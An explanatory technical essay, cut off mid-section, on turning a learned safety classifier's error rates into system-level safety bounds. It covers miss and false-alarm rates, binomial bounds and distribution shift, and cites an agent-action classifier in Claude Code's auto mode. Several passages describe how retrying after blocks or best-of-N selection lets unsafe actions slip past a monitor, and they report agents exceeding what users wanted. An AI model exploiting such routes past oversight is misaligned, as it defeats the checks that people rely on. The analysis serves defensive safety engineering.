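# Carrying a learned safety classifier's error rate into the final safety guarantee

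## Checking a system against a trained classifier

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes the requirement in a formal language, describes the system in compatible terms, and runs a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample. A proof covers every input in its scope, not only the ones somebody tested. The method depends on a formal specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as a precise, mathematical statement of what the system should do.

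Many requirements for AI systems, such as "stop if a person is in the path" and "do not produce harmful text", are clear enough to a human reader, but nobody knows how to write them as exact conditions on pixels or characters. A common workaround is to train a classifier to recognise the property and then check the system against the classifier's outputs. A classifier used this way is a learned specification, and because it makes mistakes, a guarantee about the whole system has to allow for them.

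### Why some properties have no definition

Safety requirements for software are often written as temporal-logic formulas, which combine words like "always", "never" and "before" with atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at a given moment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on checking agents built from language models, gives the example that authentication must precede data access. A log can show when each of these events happened. Translating English into the right formula is difficult. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language had the correct meaning. But even with a perfect translation of "whenever a person is in the path, brake", checking the requirement still depends on a way to determine when a person is in the path.

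Dictionary definitions don't help much in specifying what counts as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", which read literally excludes a child in a pushchair. Replacing the definition with "person" includes the child but leaves "person" undefined. One could try to define a pedestrian by parts, such as legs, arms, a torso and a head. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the result a grounding problem, because a leg is no easier to specify in pixels than a pedestrian. Variation in weather, light and camera angle makes the specification even harder, so *CAMUS* (2019) uses simulated scenes, where the simulator itself can become part of the formal problem.

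We can expect this difficulty wherever people use machine learning for perception. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if someone could write down exactly when an image shows a given animal, we would probably not need the neural network, because we could use the definition instead.

### What a proof about the verdict establishes

A classifier can serve as the whole specification, so that the only requirement is that the classifier does not flag the system's output. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a specification of this form, with a single yes-or-no variable called "harm" whose probability depends on which theory of the world is correct. A trained harm classifier is one practical stand-in for such a variable.

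Alternatively, the classifier can supply one proposition inside a larger formula. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked this out for a car that must slow down at stop signs. One network, f, takes the camera image x and issues driving commands. They train a second network, g, only to recognise stop signs, and call it a specification network. The requirement becomes:

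for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both sides are now functions that a computer can evaluate, and a solver can search for an image that breaks the rule.

The check involves three things that are easy to confuse. The true property is whether a stop sign is really there, as determined by the best available ground truth (usually careful human labelling). The verdict is the output of the classifier g, and f is the system being checked. The proof relates f to g and does not involve the true property.

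If g answers "no" to every image, the rule holds for any f, even one that never brakes, and the proof is valid. A more likely problem is that f and g learned from the same photographs and both miss signs half covered in snow. The rule still holds for those images. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the specification network on a different dataset, preferably with a different architecture. They also imagine regulators or inspection bodies issuing reference networks for everyone to use, in which case one network's errors would affect many certificates.

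In their experiments on small networks trained on German traffic signs, the verifier proved in every case that when the specification network recognised a given sign, the network under check named the same sign. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run that finished. They suspect the traffic sign proofs succeeded because they had shrunk the images to 16 by 16 pixels. These proofs cover every possible image of that size, far more than any test could, but they establish only that the two networks agree, not that either identifies real road signs correctly.

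The proof is still worth having, because it confines the danger to one place. Wherever g answers "yes", f must decelerate. So f can fail at a real sign only where g overlooked it:

P(sign present and f does not decelerate) ≤ P(sign present and g(x) = "no").

The right-hand side is a statistical quantity that depends on which images turn up on the road, so it can't be derived from f and g alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes a similar dependence explicit in its general scheme for AI guarantees, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee is that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. If the specification is learned, someone also has to measure how well it matches what people meant.

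### Misses, calibration and confidence

A classifier either flags a case as a violation or passes it. The miss rate is the share of true violations that it passes (misses), and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags (false alarms). For a detector of people or stop signs, a "violation" is the presence of the thing it should detect. Other quantities divide the same number of misses by a different total, such as the joint miss probability (all cases) and the residual violation rate (passed cases only). Confusing these quantities can change a safety figure by a large factor.

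Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. Engineers choose a threshold, or measure the errors at a given threshold, using a calibration set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

The usual assumption that justifies applying a result from the calibration set to the next case in operation is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Informally, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order, so the new case is statistically no different from the old ones. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Photographs drawn at random from a drawer without replacement are also exchangeable,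 although they are not independent, since each draw changes what remains. A sequence of summer photographs followed by winter ones is not exchangeable.

Even with exchangeable data, a finite sample can mislead, so a measured error rate comes with a confidence level. Suppose an engineer tests a detector on 300 independent photographs in which a person really is in the path, and the detector flags all 300. If its failure probability, meaning its chance of missing a person, were exactly 1%, it would still flag all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure probability would make that result less likely. An engineer who declares "below 1%" only after 300 correct results therefore makes a false declaration in at most 4.9% of such tests, whatever the detector is like. This is what "we are 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%" means.

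The statement "the failure probability is below 1%" concerns the detector alone and is either true or false. The 95% describes how reliable the test procedure is over many repetitions. A detector that misses 1.1% of people would still pass about 3.6% of the time and receive the same 95% certificate as any other detector that passes. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this particular detector has a failure probability below 1%. Calculating that would require knowing how common bad detectors were before the test.

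### Markov chains and probabilistic model checking

Checking a single verdict is rarely enough, because a robot or a car makes thousands of decisions and the danger builds up over the sequence. Engineers often describe such sequences with a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines the discrete-time version as a set of states, a starting state, the transition probabilities, and labels recording which atomic propositions hold in each state. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that such a model satisfies a temporal-logic formula, such as the chance of ever reaching a state labelled "success", or checks whether that chance is at least 0.9. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026)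 demonstrates the method on a children's board game in which players throw a die and try to gather all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has around 22,500 states, and the program finds the winning probability by solving equations over them rather than by playing the game thousands of times. Players sometimes choose which fruit to take, which makes the model a Markov decision process, but fixing a strategy for them turns it back into a Markov chain. In safety engineering, the same calculation can give the probability of a collision. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes its use in assessing safety integrity levels, the acceptable failure probabilities or rates that underlie many technical standards. The accuracy of the result depends on the transition probabilities, so when a learned detector steers the system, they should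 include the detector's errors.

### When operation differs from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to measure the classifier's error and the data the system receives in operation. The input is denoted x and its true label y.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of true labels for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A worn camera mounting can have the same effect, as can taking a car designed for American roads to Britain. The miss rate will usually change, because the detector now receives more (or possibly fewer) of the images it handles badly.

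Label shift means that the label y becomes more or less common while the inputs belonging to each label look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which more people have the disease, so a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have it. A diagnostic classifier's miss rate does not change, because it is measured only on sick patients and they look the same as before, but the number of missed patients rises because more people are sick.

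The third form is concept shift, a change in what counts as a violation. The same survey describes a pattern of hazy patches on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Similarly, rewriting a content policy would change the correct labels for some texts, so a harmful-text classifier's error rate could jump even if its verdicts stayed the same.

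Safety engineers limit their exposure to these problems by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions their safety claim covers. Hodge and colleagues stress that guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside this domain, and that in a complex environment it is not simple to tell when a system has left it.

### From error rate to safety claim

Getting from a fallible classifier to a claim about a system takes four steps. The first is to measure the classifier's error on labelled cases that resemble operation. The second is to set the threshold by choosing how many false alarms to accept for fewer misses. Conformal calibration is one method that does this with a guarantee. A miss rate measured at one threshold no longer applies once the threshold changes. The third step is to work out how errors on single decisions affect the probability that the whole system fails over a whole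 run. The last is to state the claim with its number, its confidence level and the conditions under which it holds.

*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) is an early paper that covered the first half of this route with statistical guarantees. It uses small neural networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state from a given state within a time limit, because exact answers are slow to compute and, for most hybrid systems, impossible in general. The networks were typically trained on 20,000 labelled states, and each prediction takes about a millisecond. Across six simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a cruise controller and a helicopter, the best network for each had an accuracy of 99.25% to 99.98% on fresh states and a reported false-negative rate of 0 to 0.0033.

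Those last figures are joint miss probabilities, because the formula divides the misses by all test states, as it did in the precursor by Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), *How to Learn a Model Checker*. The miss rate divides them by the dangerous states alone, so it is higher wherever any misses occurred. In the tests where half the states were dangerous, the miss rate is double the printed number, so the 0.12% printed for a model of a spiking neuron becomes 0.24%.

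The guarantees came from a sequential test, which keeps drawing labelled states until there is enough evidence to decide. For four of the six systems, the test certified that one network design had a joint miss probability of at most 0.2%, using 2,300 to 2,900 states per system. The test's chance of a wrong decision is at most 1%, but only when the true probability is outside the range from 0.1% to 0.3%. The helicopter and an engine powertrain model were excluded because networks trained on 20,000 states were clearly not good enough on them.

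Phan and colleagues also found that lowering the neuron model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.32 halved its misses and reduced accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. The tradeoff was worse for the powertrain, where repeated retraining on newly found misses reduced misses from 0.33% to 0.15% but raised false alarms from 0.48% to 2.89%, both as shares of all test states.

A classifier that predicts whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a time limit has a large advantage in training. That property has an exact definition, so a simulator or a reachability checker can label as many states as needed. Labels for whether a person is in the path or a paragraph is harmful have to come from people, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree.

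## Which error rate the final claim needs

Suppose an AI agent proposes actions on a computer, and a classifier flags each one as unsafe or passes it. "The classifier has a 5% error rate" could describe several quantities. The right one depends on whether the engineer wants to filter the agent's actions, estimate how often the agent misbehaves, or prove something about the agent.

### Four rates from one table

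Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. The classifier has a miss rate of 5%, so it passes 5 of the unsafe actions. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it flags 990 of the 9,900 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Writing V for the event that an action is truly unsafe, the four rates are:

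- miss rate: b = P(pass | V) = 5/100 = 5%
- false-alarm rate: a = P(flag | not V) = 990/9,900 = 10%
- joint miss probability: m = P(V and pass) = 5/10,000 = 0.05%
- residual violation rate: r = P(V | pass) = 5/8,915 ≈ 0.056%

Converting the miss rate into the last two requires the base rate v = P(V), here 1%:

m = v·b

r = m / P(pass) = v·b / (v·b + (1 − v)(1 − a))

Reading the 5% miss rate as "one passed action in twenty is unsafe" overstates the danger 89-fold. The opposite mistake, treating a low residual rate as evidence of a good classifier, is worse, since a low rate may only mean that violations are rare. A classifier that passed everything would have a residual rate of only 1% here, despite a miss rate of 100%.

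Now make unsafe actions ten times as common and leave the miss and false-alarm rates alone. Of 1,000 unsafe actions the classifier passes 50, and of 9,000 safe ones it passes 8,100. The joint miss probability rises to 0.5% and the residual rate to 50/8,150, or about 0.61%. The residual rate grows slightly more than tenfold because there are also fewer safe actions to dilute the misses. The relationship is simpler in odds:

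r/(1 − r) = v/(1 − v) × b/(1 − a)

The last factor is 0.05/0.9, or 1/18, so this filter reduces the odds that an action is unsafe by a factor of 18 at either base rate. In medicine, this ratio is called the negative likelihood ratio, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016).

The recalculation assumed that the miss rate stays at 5% when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats this assumption as safe for practical purposes, but Usher-Smith and colleagues disagree. Most tests make more mistakes on borderline cases, so the miss rate depends on what share of the violations are borderline. A pregnancy test will miss a smaller share of pregnancies in an antenatal clinic, where most are well advanced, than in the wider community, where some are only days along.

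Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. In a study of hospital patients and healthy controls, the test misses 3% of infections and raises false alarms for 3% of uninfected people. In a study of the general population, it misses 28% and raises false alarms for 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, the hospital figures imply that about 0.34% of patients who test negative are infected, while the population figures imply about 3.3%. A doctor who corrected for the base rate but still used the hospital error rates would underestimate this risk almost tenfold.

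### Two bounds on true violations

Often an engineer knows how frequently the classifier flags a system but not how frequently the system really violates the requirement. Suppose the classifier flags the system with probability at most e. It either flags or passes each true violation, so

P(V) = P(V and flag) + P(V and pass).

If b is the miss rate on the system's own outputs, the first term on the right equals (1 − b)·P(V). It is also at most e, since flagged violations are only some of the flagged cases. Dividing by 1 − b gives the miss-rate bound:

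P(V) ≤ e/(1 − b), for b < 1.

If the engineer knows instead that the joint miss probability on the system's outputs is at most m, adding the two terms gives the joint-miss bound:

P(V) ≤ e + m.

If the classifier flags a system at most 0.1% of the time, a miss rate of 5% gives a bound of about 0.105%, while a joint miss probability of 0.05% gives a bound of 0.15%.

Neither bound uses the false-alarm rate, because both count every flag as a possible violation. This makes them safe but sometimes very loose. The classifier in the table flags 10.85% of actions, so the bounds are 11.4% and 10.9% when the true violation rate is 1%. They are most useful for a system whose actions the classifier rarely flags.

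### Filtering outputs at run time

When the classifier blocks whatever it flags, the people affected usually want to know the residual violation rate, which is the share of the actions that got through that were unsafe. The joint miss probability is slightly different because it is the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe and get through. Both depend on the base rate, which developers may not publish or even know.

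Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier reviews its riskier actions in place of a human. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

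The residual rate also depends on what proportion of the actions reaching the classifier are dangerous. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean that about one in 5,900 of the actions it passed was dangerous. If one in 100 were dangerous, it would be about one in 580. The 52 cases all came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may well also be the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

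The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. That mistake is less likely when an agent sends passwords to a stranger's server than when an agent told to "clean up the PR" overwrites shared history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers approved 86% of them. This comparison is sound because both faced the same commands. On a set of deliberately adversarial attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but the company warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Calculating a residual rate for ordinary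 use, however, requires the miss rate on the dangerous actions that agents ordinarily propose and how often they propose them.

### Estimating a failure rate from verdicts

Developers can also use a classifier to estimate how often a system fails, by running it over thousands of outputs and counting the flags. For this use, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the miss rate, and often more.

The flagged rate q has two parts, the violations that the classifier catches and the acceptable cases that it flags by mistake:

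q = (1 − b)·v + a·(1 − v) = a + (1 − a − b)·v

With the numbers in the table, 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.01 gives 10.85%, as it should. Solving for the true rate gives

v = (q − a)/(1 − a − b), provided a + b < 1.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a certification test on the same identity.

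The raw flagged rate equals the true rate only when v = a/(a + b). The flagged rate is too high when v is below that value and too low when v is above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge makes a model look worse than it is when fewer than 25% of its answers are wrong, and better than it is when more are wrong. Improving a model could therefore reverse the direction of the judge's bias.

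When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate is much more sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate than to errors in the assumed miss rate. Suppose the classifier in the table flags 10.85% of actions and its true false-alarm rate is 10%. If the developer assumes 9.5%, the estimated violation rate is 1.6% instead of 1%. If the developer assumes 11%, the estimate is negative, a meaningless result that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists among the method's limitations. Doubling the assumed miss rate from 5% to 10% raises the estimate only from 1% to 1.06%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same asymmetry for harmful content on online platforms. It adds that if the labelling model does worse on risky or widely viewed posts, error rates from a convenient validation set will give the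 wrong correction.

The estimator's one real advantage is under label shift, where only the share of violations changes. The miss and false-alarm rates then carry over to the new data, but the residual rate does not. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding a model's true accuracy at 50% and varying the accuracy in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only this one remained unbiased.

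A judge's error rates may differ from one system to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model grade two others on biology questions. The quantity 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Since the estimator divides by this quantity, a value near zero magnifies every error. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. To use the identity, developers therefore need both error rates for the system they are measuring, and borrowing them from another system is risky.

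### Proving that a system is never flagged

In the third use, an engineer proves that the classifier will never flag the system. For example, Xie and colleagues prove that the car slows down whenever the specification network recognises a stop sign. The probability e of a flagged failure is then zero.

Putting e = 0 and the calibration set's 5% miss rate into the miss-rate bound gives 0/0.95 = 0, which appears to prove that the system is perfectly safe even though the classifier misses one violation in twenty.

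The filter from the table is a counterexample. The agent and its filter together form a system that carries out only the actions the classifier passes. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same action, it will never flag anything this system does. Yet 5 of the 8,915 actions the system carries out are unsafe.

The arithmetic in the bound is correct, but the premise about b is false. The bound requires the miss rate on the system's own violations. The 5% figure is the miss rate on the 100 unsafe actions the agent proposed, and the filter removed the 95 that the classifier recognised. All five that remain are misses, so the miss rate on the combined system's violations is 5/5 = 100%. With this value, the bound becomes 0/0 and gives no information.

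This holds for any system that the classifier never flags, however its designers achieved it. The classifier misses any violations such a system still has. A larger calibration set would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the old 5%. The finished system's violations are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set, because which violations remained depended on the classifier's verdicts.

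*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimator could not correct for the missed defects, because its estimate is always zero or less when nothing is flagged. Part of the cause was that the gate reacted only when the agent crashed, failed to answer or broke a hard-coded rule, and nobody had connected it to the language model that scored quality. In a related set of 220 conversations, that model reported a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still flagged none. Connecting the two would have led the gate to flag more conversations, but the operators could not tell from the absence of flags whether the agent was good or the gate was bad.

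### Why the joint miss probability survives

The joint-miss bound still holds when e = 0 and becomes P(V) ≤ m, where m is the joint miss probability on the finished system's outputs. The engineer measured the joint miss rate on other outputs, but that rate can be applied to the finished system if the two sets of outputs are not too different.

The density ratio w(x) is how many times likelier an output x is from the finished system than in the calibration data. Suppose it never exceeds some number W. Then every set of outputs, whatever it contains, is at most W times as likely under the new system as it was in the calibration data. One such set is "unsafe outputs that the classifier passes". Therefore

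P_new(V) ≤ e + W·m_old.

The calculation is exact for the filtered agent. The filter discards 10.85% of proposals, so each action it passes becomes 1/0.8915 ≈ 1.12 times as likely as before. Multiplying the old joint miss probability of 0.05% by 1.12 gives a violation rate of 0.056%.

The miss rate can't be carried over to a new system this way because it is a fraction of the violations, and a new system can change which violations occur. The filter barely changed the number of misses but cut the number of violations from 100 to 5, which raised the miss rate. The joint miss probability is a fraction of all cases, so removing the easy violations can't inflate it in the same way.

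The argument holds only if the classifier and its threshold are unchanged and a given output is just as likely to count as a violation as it was in the calibration data. Above all, someone has to justify W. If the new system can produce an output that could never have appeared in the calibration data, no finite W exists. Even a finite W may be too large to help. With m = 0.05%, for example, the bound reaches 100% at W = 2,000. When the ratio varies from input to input and can be estimated, reweighting the calibration data may give a tighter result.

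### Searching for outputs that pass

A system can increase W by retrying until the classifier accepts an action. Suppose the 100 unsafe proposals in the table came from 100 tasks on which the agent only ever proposes unsafe actions. With one attempt per task, the classifier's 5% miss rate lets 5 unsafe actions through. If the verdicts are independent, about 14 get through with three attempts per task, and all 100 get through with unlimited attempts.

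Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent try another approach after a block, but hands control to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safer path, so the three-attempt calculation assumes worse behaviour than usual. The calculation still shows why the safety argument needs a limit on retries. With K fresh attempts from an unchanged source, no output becomes more than K times as likely, so W is at most K. If the agent adapts its next attempt to the reason for the refusal, the source has changed and K no longer limits W.

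Choosing the best of several outputs creates the same problem. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that generate N answers, discard those that a safety classifier flags and return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. If the reward model always scores the unsafe answers that the classifier missed above the others, the probability of returning one is 1 − (1 − m)^N. At m = 0.05%, this is 4.9% for 100 answers, 39% for 1,000 and 95% for about 6,000. The density-ratio bound N·m gives 5% for 100 answers, which is almost exact in this worst case.

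Real reward models can be less extreme. Wachi and colleagues tested the method on 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. When the system generated a single answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were labeled unsafe. Choosing among 256 answers raised this rate to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another, using the same answers and filter. A separate learned classifier assigned the labels, so these percentages measure how often it disagreed with the filter, and the true rates of unsafe answers could be different.

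They also derive a guarantee that limits the average square of the density ratio, C, instead of the ratio's maximum. The ratio compares the system's final choices with the outputs that pass the filter. If r is the residual rate among those outputs, selection can change it by at most √((C − 1)·r·(1 − r)). For the table's residual rate of 0.056% and C = 2, the unsafe share could reach about 2.4%. A maximum ratio of 2 would limit it to 0.11%. The weaker assumption is easier to satisfy, but it allows the system to concentrate on a few rare outputs, which may be the unsafe ones the filter missed.

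Another approach is to require more of the classifier. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that check written arguments step by step. They point out that a low average error rate offers no guarantee if a language model can keep revising a rejected argument until the classifier accepts it. Their stronger goal is a classifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty argument. This guarantee holds however the model searches, provided the problems still come from the same source as the training problems.

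The number of examples needed to learn this can grow in proportion to the number of candidate classifiers if each problem has many correct solutions, the learner sees only one of them, and the classifier must accept most of them. For an ordinary low error rate, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proposes learning interactively instead, and proves that a fixed set of expert demonstrations cannot in general provide the same guarantees. Balcan and colleagues also assume that one of the candidates is a perfect classifier, which is plausible for checking Sudoku solutions but much less so for judging whether a paragraph is harmful.

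## Measuring the miss rate on held-out data

The calculations so far used a known miss rate, but in practice an engineer has to estimate it by collecting true violations that were not used in training, running the classifier on them and counting how many it passes.

### The exact binomial bound

A classifier that has stopped learning always gives the same verdict on the same image, but Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that its probability of failure comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which images will turn up next, and the classifier gets some of them wrong. A miss rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the source of violations.

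Suppose the engineer fixes the classifier and its threshold, then draws n violations independently from the relevant source. Each one is a miss with probability b, so the number of misses K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · bⁱ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n violations. A higher miss rate makes a small count less likely. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the largest miss rate b at which a count of k or fewer has probability at least δ. With δ = 0.05, the confidence level is 95%, because the bound falls below the true miss rate only when the count is so low that a count that low or lower had less than a 5% chance. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves this for any classifier and any source of data, and notes that the only assumption nobody can verify is that the draws are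 independent.

The filter in the previous section missed 5 of 100 unsafe actions. If those 100 were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the filter's miss rate would be 10.2%, about twice the measured rate.

When there are no misses, the formula reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which gives

b ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the upper 95% bound is about 3/n. This is the calculation behind the earlier test with 300 photographs. Turning it round gives the number of violations a test needs:

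| Upper 95% bound on the miss rate | Violations needed, no misses | Violations needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| one in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.7 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

b ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Hoeffding's formula also works for averages of any scores between 0 and 1, such as graded severity ratings, to which the binomial formula does not apply. For a low miss rate, though, its bound is very loose. With no misses among 2,995 violations, it gives 2.2% where the exact bound is 0.1%, and bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million violations. This is because the formula allows for as much random variation as a rate near 50% would produce, while counts of rare events vary far less. The two methods give closer results when the measured rate is nearer 50%. For 38 errors in 100 cases, Langford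 calculates a 90% interval of 26% to 50% from Hoeffding's formula and 30% to 47% from the exact one. He also warns against the common practice of taking two standard deviations either side of the measured rate, because if a test finds no errors, that interval has zero width, as if the classifier were perfect.

### Finding enough violations

Only true violations count towards n, because a classifier can't miss a violation that isn't there. If 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, someone has to label about 300,000 random actions to collect 2,995 unsafe ones. If one in 10,000 is unsafe, they have to label about 30 million. Reviewing only the actions the classifier flags would require much less labeling, but it would find only violations the classifier caught, so the measured miss rate would always be zero.

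An engineer who needs only the joint miss probability m can count every random case toward the sample size. Flagged cases don't need labels, since a flagged case cannot be a miss. If 2,995 random cases contain no missed violation, m is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if 1% of cases are violations, a classifier that misses a tenth of them also has an m of 0.1%, so this result gives little information about the miss rate.

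Another option is to generate violations. Phan and colleagues started simulations in unsafe states and ran them backwards, which produced as many dangerous starting states as they wanted. A bound from such data applies to the simulator's mix of violations, which may differ from the mix in operation. When they tested on states that the systems were likely to visit, instead of states spread evenly over all possibilities, the overall error rate rose from 0.05% to 0.86% for the cruise controller and fell from 3.3% to zero for the powertrain. They had also replaced half of the training data, so the change in test states may not fully explain these differences.

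They also searched for misses directly, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising candidates. This is a good way to find errors to fix, but the number of misses it finds doesn't measure the miss rate. For the powertrain, each search found about 70 misses throughout 150 rounds of retraining, even though retraining was making misses rarer among random test states. A search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound on the miss rate either, because its candidates are not random draws from the violations that occur in operation.

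The bound on the miss rate can be too low when many of the test violations come from the same source. Suppose 3,000 photographs of pedestrians are frames from 30 video clips, 100 from each, and the detector catches all of them. Treating the frames as independent gives a bound of 0.1%. But if a detector that recognises a pedestrian in one frame nearly always does so in the rest of the clip, the test contains little more than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is 9.5%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly affected reliability claims.

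### Reused data and wrong labels

The binomial bound assumes that the engineer chose the classifier and threshold before seeing the test data. However, the zero-miss bound still holds if the engineer uses the test data to set a single threshold as high as possible without missing any of its 2,995 violations. The true miss rate at that threshold can exceed 0.1% only if the sample contains none of the lowest-scoring 0.1% of violations. The chance of that is 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or 5%. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) proves a general version for a single threshold chosen to meet a fixed target, and conformal calibration uses a similar idea.

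The bound fails when the engineer tunes several thresholds at once. Suppose a detector has a separate threshold for each of ten equally common lighting conditions, and the engineer sets each one as high as possible without missing any of 300 violations from that condition. The detector catches all 3,000, so the zero-miss formula gives a bound of 0.1%. But a new violation has a 1 in 301 chance of scoring lower than all 300 from its condition, so the miss rate is 0.33% on average. If engineers repeated this procedure, the supposed 95% bound would be correct only about once in 900 attempts, instead of at least 95% of the time.

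Testing one version after another on the same violations is also risky. If twenty detectors with a 1% miss rate miss violations independently, the chance that at least one of them catches all 299 violations in a test is 64%. The engineer can save a fresh set of violations for the final version, or require 99.75% confidence from each of the twenty, which doubles the number of violations needed.

Wrong labels can make the bound invalid even if nobody reuses the data. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of the 1,000 true violations in a test set, a miss rate of 2%. The human labellers find the same cases difficult and mark 15 of those 20 as acceptable. The engineer then counts 5 misses among 985 violations, or 0.5%, and calculates an upper 95% bound of about 1.1%, well below the true 2%. More data with the same rate of labelling errors would tend to move the bound closer to 0.5%, making the engineer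 more confident in the wrong figure.

The opposite mistake, marking acceptable cases as violations, can make the classifier look worse than it is. If three of the 2,995 "violations" are really acceptable and the classifier correctly passes them, the test wrongly counts three misses. A zero-miss result is therefore unlikely unless the labels' error rate is about as low as the miss rate the engineer hopes to prove.

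Sometimes the classifier's verdict affects how analysts can determine the true label. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, the recorded outcome may show whether it was safe. If the monitor brakes, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The misses therefore come from recorded events, while the caught violations, which make up most of n, come from a simulator. If the simulator predicted too many crashes, analysts would count some needless braking as caught violations and underestimate the miss rate. Salako and Muhammad's calculations treat the labels as correct.

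### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone cannot establish the lowest failure rates that some safety-critical systems need. The argument of Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, rests on four premises:

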